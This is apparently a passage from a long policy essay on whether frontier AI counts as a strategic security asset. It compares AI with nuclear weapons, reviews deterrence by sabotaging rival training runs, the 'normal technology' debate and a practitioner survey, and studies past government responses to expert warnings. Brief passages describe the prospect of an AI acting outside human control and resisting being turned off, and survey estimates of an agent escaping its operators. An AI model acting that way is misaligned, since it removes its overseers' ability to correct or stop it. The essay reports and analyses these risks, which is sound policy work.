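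In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. That assurance looks weaker since Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. Military planning moves far more slowly than AI. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. In making such plans, military planners assume that rivals' science will advance at a familiar pace.

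Frontier AI also has an externality, but it has changed since 2020. Ding and Dafoe worried that private investors would underinvest in AI because they could not capture most of the gains. Companies planning ever larger training runs hardly have that problem, but they are more likely to underspend on security. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model, or a customer uses one to attack a water system, most of the damage falls on people who never dealt with the company, so the company has reason to spend less on guarding and restricting its models than the country would want.

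Nationalization is the weakest factor, because a lead in models doesn't last. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had put the lag in cyber skills, which matter more for security, at six to seven months. Open-weight models are further behind the true frontier, because the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. Even so, a government could probably count on being the only one with a particular ability for months rather than years.

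Even after a model is published, a country with a million advanced chips can run far more copies of it than a country with ten thousand. Computing capacity therefore scores much higher on nationalization than any single model. Ding and Dafoe list integrated circuits as strategic from 1980 onward.

A high score doesn't determine the right policy. When Ding and Dafoe wrote, American companies had about half the world market for chipmaking equipment. Restricting sales to China would exploit Chinese dependence, but it could also push customers to European and Japanese competitors and weaken the American lead.

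### AI beside other dual-use technologies

People who want governments to act on AI often compare it to nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that comparisons with electricity or the printing press miss the danger, and recommend treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. The table compares frontier AI with nuclear weapons and three other technologies.

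| | Scarce material | Ease of copying | Private ownership | Attack and defence | Visibility to inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium, plutonium | Hard without the material and large plants | Very little; states own the weapons | Attack far ahead | Fairly good; plants are large and material is measurable |
| Cryptography | None | Very easy; it is mathematics and software | Extensive | Defence ahead while the mathematics holds | Very poor |
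| Advanced chips | Specialised manufacturing equipment | Very hard | Almost total | Depends on the use | Moderate; sellers can keep records, but smugglers can hide chips |
| Biotechnology | Some pathogens and ingredients | Moderate; methods are public, laboratory skill is not | Mixed | Attack ahead for engineered pathogens | Poor; legitimate and weapons work look alike |
| Frontier AI | Advanced chips | Trivial with the weights; otherwise rivals catch up in months | Almost total | Attack ahead against old systems, unclear elsewhere | Good for large data centres, poor for what runs inside |

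The comparison with uranium works best for the supply chain. Uranium ore turned out to be plentiful, so states control the enriched material, which is difficult to make. Advanced chips are also difficult to make, and few companies can make them. Hendrycks and colleagues add that computing power correlates at over 95 percent with performance on standard benchmarks, and they compare this to how the amount of fissile material affects a bomb's yield.

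The physics of a bomb doesn't change, but researchers keep reducing the computation needed for a given AI result. If that amount halves every seven months, as Aschenbrenner assumed, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,250 in 21 months. Chip controls can therefore delay a rival's access to a particular ability, but they weaken every year unless the government tightens them. They are more effective at limiting how many copies of a model a rival can run.

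Hendrycks and colleagues argue that patch lag, the time that known flaws go unrepaired, gives attackers an advantage over defenders. Operators of power grids and water plants may leave software unrepaired for years because they cannot interrupt service or the developer has gone out of business. An attacker needs only one flaw, so a defender has to deal with all of them. As Hendrycks and colleagues concede, the argument is less convincing for software such as the Chrome browser, which its developer updates constantly.

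Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. In this respect AI is closer to biotechnology and cryptography than to nuclear weapons, which probably slows its recognition as a national-security matter. According to Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance*, leaders feel less urgency about controlling dual-use information technologies because the harms are intangible and the uses ambiguous, especially when control would mean giving up a national advantage.

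### RAND's five problems

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the American military, put a question to a Senate subcommittee. What would the government do if a company announced that its next model could match a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans? His testimony, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, drew on a paper he had written with Joel Predd a month earlier. It covers five problems:

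1. AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to strike back.
2. It might gradually shift the balance of power by changing what wins wars, for instance whether it pays to have a few precise weapons or a mass of cheap ones.
3. It might coach people without expertise through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
4. It might act on its own, outside human control, and resist attempts to turn it off.
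5. The race to build it might itself cause a conflict, because a government that fears a rival's breakthrough may strike first or start an arms build-up.

Mitre called AGI plausible and its timing uncertain, and only some of the problems depend on AGI arriving. A race can become dangerous because leaders believe that AGI is close, even if they are wrong. Forecasts based on scaling curves could therefore make the world less safe by persuading people that AGI is close.

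The problems also fit Ding and Dafoe's test unevenly. A wonder weapon or a shift in military power helps one country at another's expense, which is what the nationalization factor measures. A home-made pathogen or an AI outside anyone's control threatens the United States and China alike, so it scores low on that factor even if it could kill many people. The test was designed for rivalry between states and gives too little weight to dangers they share. AI can therefore be a security matter without being a strategic asset in Ding and Dafoe's sense, and getting ahead of China does not remedy the shared dangers.

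### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivalry itself could keep states from racing to superintelligence. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

1. A state that builds superintelligence first will either control it or lose control of it. With control, it may gain such an advantage that every rival is at its mercy. Without control, everyone is in danger.
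2. Rivals face a threat to their survival in both cases, so they have reason to stop the project before it finishes.
3. They have the means to do so. Spies can learn what to target, and hackers or insiders can quietly spoil a training run. If that fails, a state can attack the cooling or power supply, and in the last resort it can fire missiles at the data centre.
4. The builder cannot protect the project well. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.
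5. Each state therefore expects its rivals to wreck any bid for dominance, and holds back.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep this stable by making clear which acts would provoke which response, building large data centres far from cities, and letting rivals inspect them. They see the result as a temporary standoff that allows time for verification.

The third step is fairly strong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, shows that covert sabotage of a guarded technical project can succeed. The fifth is much weaker because a government would have to judge from incomplete intelligence which training run threatens its survival, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. A government that watched only for large pretraining runs could easily miss gains from later stages of training.

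The advice to keep cyberattacks covert is also in tension with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues favour attacks that leave few signs, and note that the unpredictable failures of training runs provide cover. But a government that blames a failed run on a software bug learns nothing about its rivals' resolve, and one that suspects sabotage may blame the wrong country. Generous and colleagues list the loss of confident attribution as one way deterrence can fail.

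*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is a promising alternative to a race but probably could not stop AI progress permanently. Deterrence would slow the most advanced projects for a while, at the risk of military escalation. If companies made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Better security against theft, which nearly everyone in this debate wants, could therefore undermine the milder forms of deterrence.

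Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as the existing state of affairs. For that to be true, leaders in Washington and Beijing would already have to believe that superintelligence is near enough to fight over. MAIM depends on governments having already recognised the danger, so it cannot help explain how they come to recognise it.

### The "normal technology" reply

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people stayed in control. They distinguish between the invention of new methods, the development of products, and diffusion, the process by which a technology spreads into ordinary use. Rapid progress in methods can have almost no effect on diffusion.

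Electricity is their main historical example. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, productivity gains were still hard to find. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers before electric power made them more productive. Adoption is slower still where errors have serious consequences. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

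Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. The survey predates agents that can complete many hours of work, so it is weak evidence about 2026. The argument from organisational change holds up better, because a hospital's procedures and an army's doctrine do not change just because a model gets faster.

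Military history offers similar cases. Germany had more advanced radar than Britain before the Second World War, but its navy kept the work from its air force. When British bombers raided Germany two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but nobody sent fighters. Britain, by contrast, had connected its radar to a working air-defence system. Ding and Dafoe similarly think that AI's spread through the economy and the armed forces matters most, will probably take decades, and gets too little attention from people preoccupied with chips.

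Mitre agrees that adopting a technology has usually mattered more than inventing it. An OpenAI paper on international security also gives more weight to general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength than to particular weapons. If they are right, being first to AGI is a poor measure of national power, and a government should worry at least as much about whether its agencies can use the models they already have.

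The best reply is that attackers do not need to wait for institutions to change. Hospitals and banks need tools that are right nearly every time, but a criminal gang can send an agent against ten thousand networks and profit from breaking into five. The gang has no regulator, and failed attempts do it little harm. The slow diffusion of useful applications is therefore weak evidence of how quickly harmful ones will spread, at least in hacking. Biological attacks are different because someone still has to do difficult laboratory work.

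The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035, but objects that a technology isn't normal just because its effects are gradual, at least at first. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) makes the more practical argument that security leaders need plans for events that may come this decade, whether or not they expect them. This is a sensible case for contingency planning, but on its own it would justify preparing for almost anything, and a government still has to decide how much to spend.

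In a follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor respond to a critic who accepted that AI's economic effects so far looked normal, but thought that cyber and biological dangers justified restricting what companies may release. They argue instead for resilience, making society better able to withstand attacks, but admit that governments have been reluctant to pay for it. Generous and colleagues, who are far more alarmed about AI, describe the same reluctance to spend money on threats that may never materialise.

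The two sides disagree less about whether AI is strategic than their papers' titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as their model of a normal technology, and Ding and Dafoe list it as a strategic asset from 1890 to 1920. Like electricity, frontier AI qualifies as strategic because its benefits spread through the whole economy. The chips behind it qualify because a rival can cut off the supply. An individual model qualifies for a few months, until others catch up. None of this requires a government to treat AI as an emergency. The case for exceptional measures depends on the speed of misuse and on loss of control, which the formula does not measure well.

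### What security practitioners believe

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, gives the full results of the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of practitioners. The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Between 30 April and 15 July, 111 people completed the survey, and each could claim $150. Of these, 87 percent had served in the US government or still did, for a median of ten years. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, was a partner in the project and supported it financially.

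Respondents most often chose misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, when asked for the three greatest threats AI poses to national security.

| Threat from AI | Share placing it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Misuse by adversaries | 72 percent |
| Automated disinformation | 51 percent |
| Security flaws in AI systems | 39 percent |
| Humans gradually ceding decisions to AI | 39 percent |

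The respondents' median date for AGI-like systems was 2032, and 80 percent expected them by 2035. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, though 20 respondents said it would never happen. Aschenbrenner's date of 2027 is early by this group's standards, but most of them expect AGI well within the service life of weapons the Pentagon is buying today.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, defined as more than 10 million deaths before 2050, and how much risk of one society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. They report that 61 percent put the likelihood at or above their own limit. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, so this is about 34 people, or 31 percent of the full sample. About nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, so their estimates could still be below their limits. The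 safest conclusion is that 25 people, or 45 percent of the 56, think the risk is higher than society should accept. The report's foreword overstates the finding by attributing it to "a majority of respondents".

The answers on loss of control are also hard to interpret. The median respondent gave a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. Yet only 26 percent of respondents put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 10 percent or more, and most put the chance of extinction below 1 percent. Many must have been thinking of something much milder than the disasters that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, perhaps a single agent that escapes its operators for a while.

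Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who already think AI is important. Eighty-five percent of respondents work on AI risks or opportunities as part of their job, and all were based in the United States. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour those near the top, and 16 people answered in interviews, where they may have wanted to sound responsible. The results therefore can't show what the Pentagon or the State Department as a whole believes.

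The respondents largely agreed with Ding on diffusion. They named skilled staff, usable data and faster procurement as the main conditions for military success with AI, and one wrote that "whichever military has the highest learning rate will outperform others", even if its AI is slightly worse. Among the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions, 88 percent expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains for defenders, but 57 percent expected the balance between attack and defence to shift toward attackers.

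The threat question compared dangers from AI only with each other, not with threats such as Russian missiles or a war over Taiwan. The answers therefore show that respondents mention AI as a threat, but not how much priority they give it. Respondents were pessimistic about the country's response to AI threats. When asked what its defences lacked, 59 percent chose speed of response, and many described a security establishment that still underestimates the pace of change. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

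## How specialist warnings reached governments in the past

Specialists warned governments about new technical dangers long before AI. Records of some of those warnings show who delivered them, what evidence they had and how long officials took to act. Political scientists have offered two explanations for why governments act on some warnings within months and leave others unused for years.

### Two accounts of expert influence

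The political scientist Peter Haas argues that officials turn to specialists when they must decide a technical question without knowing enough to tell where their country's interest lies. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, Haas (1992) calls such a group of specialists an epistemic community, a network of professionals whose expertise in a field gives them authority on the policies that depend on it. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for weighing evidence, and a practical programme they want adopted.

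In Haas's account, specialists gain influence when officials are uncertain and ask for advice. The specialists describe the problem in a way that makes some responses look sensible and others foolish, and those who then get jobs in ministries and agencies make that description part of routine work. Haas concedes that officials don't always notice how little they understand, and often ask only after a crisis or shock. Sometimes a scientific finding provides the shock by reaching the news and putting officials under pressure. The strong version of the scaling argument, in which officials act on the curves alone, requires the curves to produce this kind of shock.

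Haas also observes that politics tends to settle a question when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts have split into factions. AI specialists are badly split, even over whether to compare AI to nuclear weapons or to electricity, so an official can find a qualified adviser to support almost any policy.

John Kingdon, another American political scientist, gave experts a smaller part. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* deals with situations that people can reasonably see in more than one way. Kingdon described three streams that run through government more or less independently. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to regard as problems, the policy stream of proposals that specialists have worked out, and the politics stream of elections, public mood and changes of personnel. Policy changes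 when someone joins the three during a short "window of opportunity". Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the idea to the 1972 "garbage can" model, in which people with a favourite solution look for a problem it might solve.

Attention usually shifts to other issues before anyone can design a response from scratch, so a solution often has to be ready before officials want one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows of opportunity for policy change close unused.

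Haas's account implies that a good warning should work once officials are puzzled enough to ask for help, while Kingdon's implies that the same warning can fail for ten years and then succeed without new evidence. The case of nuclear fission fits Haas's account fairly well, and computer security fits Kingdon's much better.

### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that bombarding uranium with neutrons split its nuclei. If each split released more neutrons, these could split other nuclei in a chain reaction, and a fast enough chain reaction would make a bomb possible.

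Newspaper readers heard that an atomic bomb might be possible before President Roosevelt did. *Science News Letter* connected fission with explosives on 11 February 1939, and in May a *New York Times* reporter wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that splits most easily, could blow a hole 100 miles wide. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, conclude that any literate layman in 1939 could have known that such weapons were conceivable. Most physicists thought them a remote prospect, and Niels Bohr said in April that making one "would take the entire efforts of a country".

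In March 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi briefed American naval and army officers. The Navy was more interested in submarine engines than explosives, and offered $1,500 for research. European governments moved faster. On 22 April a French team reported in *Nature* that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons, which made a chain reaction look feasible. On 24 April two German chemists wrote to their War Office about a possible nuclear explosive. On 26 April a British minister asked colleagues to secure Belgian uranium, and on 29 April a German government conference decided to obtain all the uranium in the country.

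That week is the closest any of these four histories comes to a published number prompting governments to act by itself. But buying up ore was a cheap precaution, and Britain nearly abandoned the research after war broke out. The episode also shows the danger of publishing. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, had begged the French team to keep its results private, and the paper alerted the people he feared.

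Szilard then drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, for Albert Einstein to sign. It said that a chain reaction might produce extremely powerful bombs, though perhaps too heavy for an aircraft to carry, and it warned of German interest. It asked for an official to keep the government and the physicists in touch, but not for public money. Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist who knew Roosevelt well, was to deliver the letter, and he waited ten weeks for a time when the president would not be preoccupied with the war.

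Alexander Sachs met Roosevelt on 11 October 1939 to present Einstein's letter. According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about the money, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning. A new Uranium Committee met on 21 October, and its report of 1 November named a bomb as a possibility, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. The government provided its first $6,000 in February 1940. The committee moved so slowly that Badash and colleagues think Einstein's letter might have ended up as a footnote without further prodding.

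In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham in Britain, made the decisive calculation of how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. Earlier estimates had run to tons, but the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) put the amount at about one pound. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) finds this figure far too low but the analysis fundamentally sound.

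Frisch and Peierls also told officials that one bomb could destroy the centre of a big city and that no shelter would help. They argued that the only effective reply was to threaten to use a similar bomb. Because one would take months to make, Britain could not wait for proof that Germany had one. To find out, they suggested watching German purchases of uranium and the movements of a particular Munich chemist. That spring the government set up a group of scientists, code-named the MAUD Committee, to study the idea.

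The person to convince in Washington was Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the government's wartime research and reported to Roosevelt. He had asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the uranium work, and its committee reported in May 1941. The committee expected the work to yield radioactive material for dropping on an enemy by 1943, naval engines in three or four years, and a bomb at some unknown date, certainly not before 1945. Bush was disappointed by this report and by a second one in July, which contained no prospect of immediate applications.

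Days later Bush received a draft of the MAUD report. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, recommended a method of separating it, and said that a bomb small enough for existing aircraft could be ready in about two years. Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941 and received permission to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost. An American committee put the cost of separating the uranium at $50 million to $100 million. On 19 January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt returned the papers with a handwritten "OK". In August the Army created the organisation that gave the Manhattan Project its name.

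Bush read the Academy's reports and the MAUD draft within about two months, which makes this an unusually clean comparison. The Academy was right about the date, since the first bomb exploded in July 1945, and the MAUD Committee was wrong by two years. But the MAUD report was more persuasive because it described something a government could build. The growing likelihood of war also helped, as did Bush's evident wish for a reason to go ahead.

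American industry had shown little interest. In October 1939 Union Carbide, which later ran the largest of the wartime separation plants, refused to lend Szilard $2,000 worth of graphite. The public read about atomic bombs in 1939 but then heard almost nothing for years. American physicists were withholding their results by mid-1940, and in June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors not to mention atomic energy, according to the Nuclear Museum. Harry Truman did not receive a full account of the project until he became president in April 1945. Most Americans learned of it from the news of Hiroshima.

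### Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1977

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Biologists first worried about it in the summer of 1971, when they heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut (Yi, 2025). Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor, feared that the altered bacteria might infect laboratory workers. Berg could not rule this out, so he put the experiment on hold.

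By the summer of 1973 other researchers had made bacteria that carried a foreign gene for antibiotic resistance. Alarmed colleagues wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences, who asked Berg for advice. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) replied publicly with *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter published in *Science* on 26 July. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would combine DNA from animal viruses with DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines.

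The letter did not estimate how likely or how deadly an accident would be, and it acknowledged that the concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Even so, every laboratory observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Szilard had made a similar request in 1939 and failed, but he was asking physicists to hide results that a rival could find independently, whereas Berg asked biologists to delay some experiments for a few months.

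The NIH set up its committee in October 1974. The following February, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists also present. Most of the scientists agreed that the work should resume under strict rules. The NIH released its guidelines on 23 June 1976, 23 months after the letter. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical protection, ranging from ordinary good practice to airlocks and protective clothing, and a level of biological protection. The middle biological level required bacteria so weakened that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

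On the day the NIH released the guidelines, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, crowded into City Hall to question scientists from Harvard and MIT about a planned laboratory. Two weeks earlier, a local weekly had run the cover line "Biohazards at Harvard". The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who disliked Harvard, told the scientists to avoid abbreviations. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reported that the city council voted 5 to 4 on 7 July for a three-month moratorium on certain experiments. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

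The council also appointed a review board of ordinary citizens, among them a public health nurse. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* says that the board heard 75 hours of testimony and unanimously approved the research under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. The council made most of the board's recommendations law in February 1977, but Congress never agreed on a bill. The board is some evidence against the common assumption that public alarm produces bad technical policy, although a single city had months to spend on one laboratory.

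The original warning succeeded in the sense that it persuaded researchers and a government agency to act before anyone was hurt. But within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, as many scientists had expected. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, thinks people both exaggerated and underestimated the danger, because they argued about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse.

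### Computer security, 1967 to 1984

In the 1960s large computers began to serve many people at once through remote terminals, so a stranger at one terminal might reach another user's files. Willis Ware, an engineer at RAND, raised the problem at a conference in April 1967. The Pentagon asked him to lead a task force, which delivered *Security Controls for Computer Systems* in February 1970. The task force concluded that existing technology could not secure a system if people without security clearances could reach it over unprotected lines. The Pentagon kept the report classified until 1975.

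The journalist Fred Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory* (2016) that the planners of the ARPANET, the Pentagon network from which the internet grew, asked not to have to include security from the start because getting the network to work was hard enough. In December 1972 the Pentagon issued a directive on protecting classified information in computers. Over the following years, official teams of hackers broke into most of the systems they tested. The break-ins gave specialists demonstrations to support their arguments, but nobody outside their circle saw them.

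In the film *WarGames*, released in June 1983, a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to Kaplan, President Reagan watched it on its opening weekend and a few days later asked his top general, John Vessey, whether this could really happen. A week later Vessey told him the problem was much worse than he thought. Reagan signed a national directive on computer security on 17 September 1984, 15 months after the film's release and more than 14 years after Ware's report.

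Officials learned nothing from the film that Ware had not already told them. Its writers had consulted him, so the film eventually carried his warning to the president. This closely fits Kingdon's account. Specialists had been working on solutions for years, and the National Security Agency had opened a computer security centre in 1981. They lacked only a president who had noticed the problem. The directive gave the agency a role in protecting some civilian systems. Congress curbed that role in 1987, and corporate boards took up computer security later still.

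### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. On 7 November the Gaither committee, a panel of prominent outsiders commissioned by President Eisenhower, told him that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground by 1959. The panel recommended about $44 billion in extra spending over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters.

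Eisenhower doubted the danger and rejected most of the shelter programme, but in January 1958 he asked Congress for more than $1 billion in extra defence money, much of it for missiles and for spreading out the bomber force. By then the *Washington Post* had revealed the secret report's main conclusions. In 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by 1961 or 1962. Senator John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

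The missile gap did not exist. American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, and in September 1961 the intelligence agencies reduced their estimate of existing Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four.

The analysts had worked out what Soviet factories could produce if their leaders ordered a maximum effort, but the leaders had not ordered one. Their first ICBM was huge, expensive and slow to fuel, so they chose to wait for a better one while Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles like sausages. AI forecasts based on computing power make a similar assumption when they treat what companies could build as what they will build. Forecasters today have much better data, though, because the companies announce their data centres and researchers test the companies' models.

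The mistake was not corrected until nearly four years after the Gaither report. The corrected estimate did not reverse the spending, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

### How long governments took and who knew first

The table shows the delay between the warning historians usually treat as the start and the first serious commitment of money, rules or organisation.

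| Risk | Warning | First official response | Serious action | Delay | Order in which people learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Einstein's letter, August 1939 | Uranium Committee, October 1939 | Roosevelt's approval, January 1942 | 29 months | Of the possibility: press and public, then the president. Of the project: government, then contractors, then the public in 1945 |
| Recombinant DNA | Berg's letter, July 1974 | NIH committee, October 1974 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 23 months | Government and public together; the industry barely existed |
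| Computer security | Ware's report, February 1970 | Pentagon directive, December 1972 | Reagan's directive, September 1984 | 14 years 7 months | Government and its contractors, then most of the public in 1983 |
| Missile gap | Gaither report, November 1957 | Eisenhower's budget request, January 1958 | The same request | 2 months | Government, then public and industry within weeks |

Governments responded fastest to the missile-gap warning, which was wrong, and slowest to one that was right. Four cases can't establish a rule, but these give no support to the idea that governments respond faster to sounder warnings. The missile-gap warning probably got a faster response because the American armed forces already had missile programmes and wanted more money for them. The Gaither committee asked officials to expand existing work, whereas Szilard and Ware wanted them to start something new.

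In some past cases the public learned as early as governments did, or earlier, contrary to the usual picture of knowledge passing from specialists to governments and then to everyone else. Berg's letter was public from its first day, and fission was in the newspapers eight months before Sachs saw Roosevelt. The public clearly learned last only where officials classified the work. With AI, companies rather than officials keep much of the most important information secret, including their strongest models and their methods.

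### What the heeded warnings shared

Officials acted on the warning about fission once it included a usable calculation, came through someone they trusted, and concerned a rival they feared. Each factor mattered, but none is enough to explain the other cases.

A calculation is useful to officials when it helps them decide what to do next. The estimate that a bomb needed one pound of uranium-235 was badly wrong, but it turned the bomb from a physicist's speculation into an engineering project with a size, a method and a price. Berg and his colleagues had no number, but they listed the experiments to stop. A scaling law is a poor warning by this standard. Like the Academy's reports to Bush, which were accurate about the date, a forecast that a model's loss will fall to 0.70 gives officials nothing to build or forbid. METR's time horizons are somewhat better because an official can picture a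 month of skilled work, but they don't show how to respond either.

The trusted intermediary was usually not the person who understood the science best. Sachs was an economist. Bush was an engineer with direct access to Roosevelt, who in June 1940 had taken less than ten minutes to approve his proposal for a new research organisation. Berg was a leading expert, but he acted through the National Academy and the NIH, which biologists already depended on for reputation and money. Ware had the confidence of the Pentagon's technical staff, which led to a report but did not bring the problem to a president's attention.

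Fear of a rival made the fission warning urgent. According to the Nuclear Museum (2014), James Conant, Bush's deputy, said of the bomb in September 1941 that "we must do it first". The Americans who feared a German bomb reasoned sensibly from what they knew, but they were mistaken, because Germany was little closer to having one at the end of the war than at the beginning.

The scientists at Asilomar faced no foreign rival in recombinant DNA research and worried instead about interference at home. One of them warned that doing nothing would bring a public backlash or legislation, according to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* lists the threat of government action among the conditions that make such self-restraint by scientists more likely. It also lists a small field and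 the support of journals, large firms and scientists with strong credentials.

Frontier AI is also a small field, with a handful of companies, but it has no counterpart to the NIH. Biologists who broke the guidelines risked losing their grants, whereas AI companies get their money from investors and customers. Berg's success is therefore better evidence that scientists will pause briefly when their funder backs the pause than that competing companies will pause.

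The missile gap complicates the pattern further because the warning had all three features and was still wrong. Analysts supplied a number, the president had chosen the messengers himself, and the rival was the Soviet Union. These features help explain why officials listened, but they don't show whether the warning was true. A government that wanted to avoid a similar mistake would need an independent way to check the number, which satellites eventually provided for the missile gap.

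### Why remembered warnings mislead

Historians write about the warnings over fission and Asilomar because those warnings led to action. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) notes that people sometimes cite Asilomar as an example of scientists identifying a danger early and reducing it. People who want governments to act on AI have the same reason to choose such cases, as Aschenbrenner did with the atomic bomb.

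Suppose, as an invented example, that specialists issue 100 serious warnings and governments act on 10. Historians later remember 9 of those 10, because they left laws, agencies and archives behind. Of the 90 ignored warnings, historians remember only the 6 that a disaster proved right. Anyone who studies the 15 remembered warnings will conclude that governments act on 60 percent of warnings, when the true rate is 10 percent.

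Most of the forgotten warnings were probably wrong, so ignoring them did no harm and nobody had a reason to write about them. A low rate of success therefore doesn't prove officials are careless. A government that acted on every alarming forecast would waste a lot of money and soon stop listening.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticizes research on Haas's idea of epistemic communities for concentrating narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases. A study of one successful group can describe how it persuaded its government, but cannot show what it had that unsuccessful groups lacked. The Center on Long-Term Risk looked for historical cases of private actors restraining a risky technology in circumstances somewhat like AI's, and found only six.

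The choice of starting date also biases the measured delays. The United States took 29 months to commit to a bomb, counting from Einstein's letter. But Szilard had thought of a chain reaction years before anyone discovered fission, and in 1936 he assigned a secret patent on it to the British Admiralty. The delay is nearly six years if counted from that assignment. The chemist Frederick Soddy had already written in 1903 that the earth was a storehouse of explosives awaiting a detonator. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed talk of usable atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, with good reason given the methods then available.

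A fairer estimate of how often warnings succeed would need a list compiled before the outcomes were known. For AI, the dated forecasts by Aschenbrenner and by Kokotajlo and colleagues meet that condition, and people will be able to score them even if they fail.

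## How computing thresholds carried the forecasts into policy

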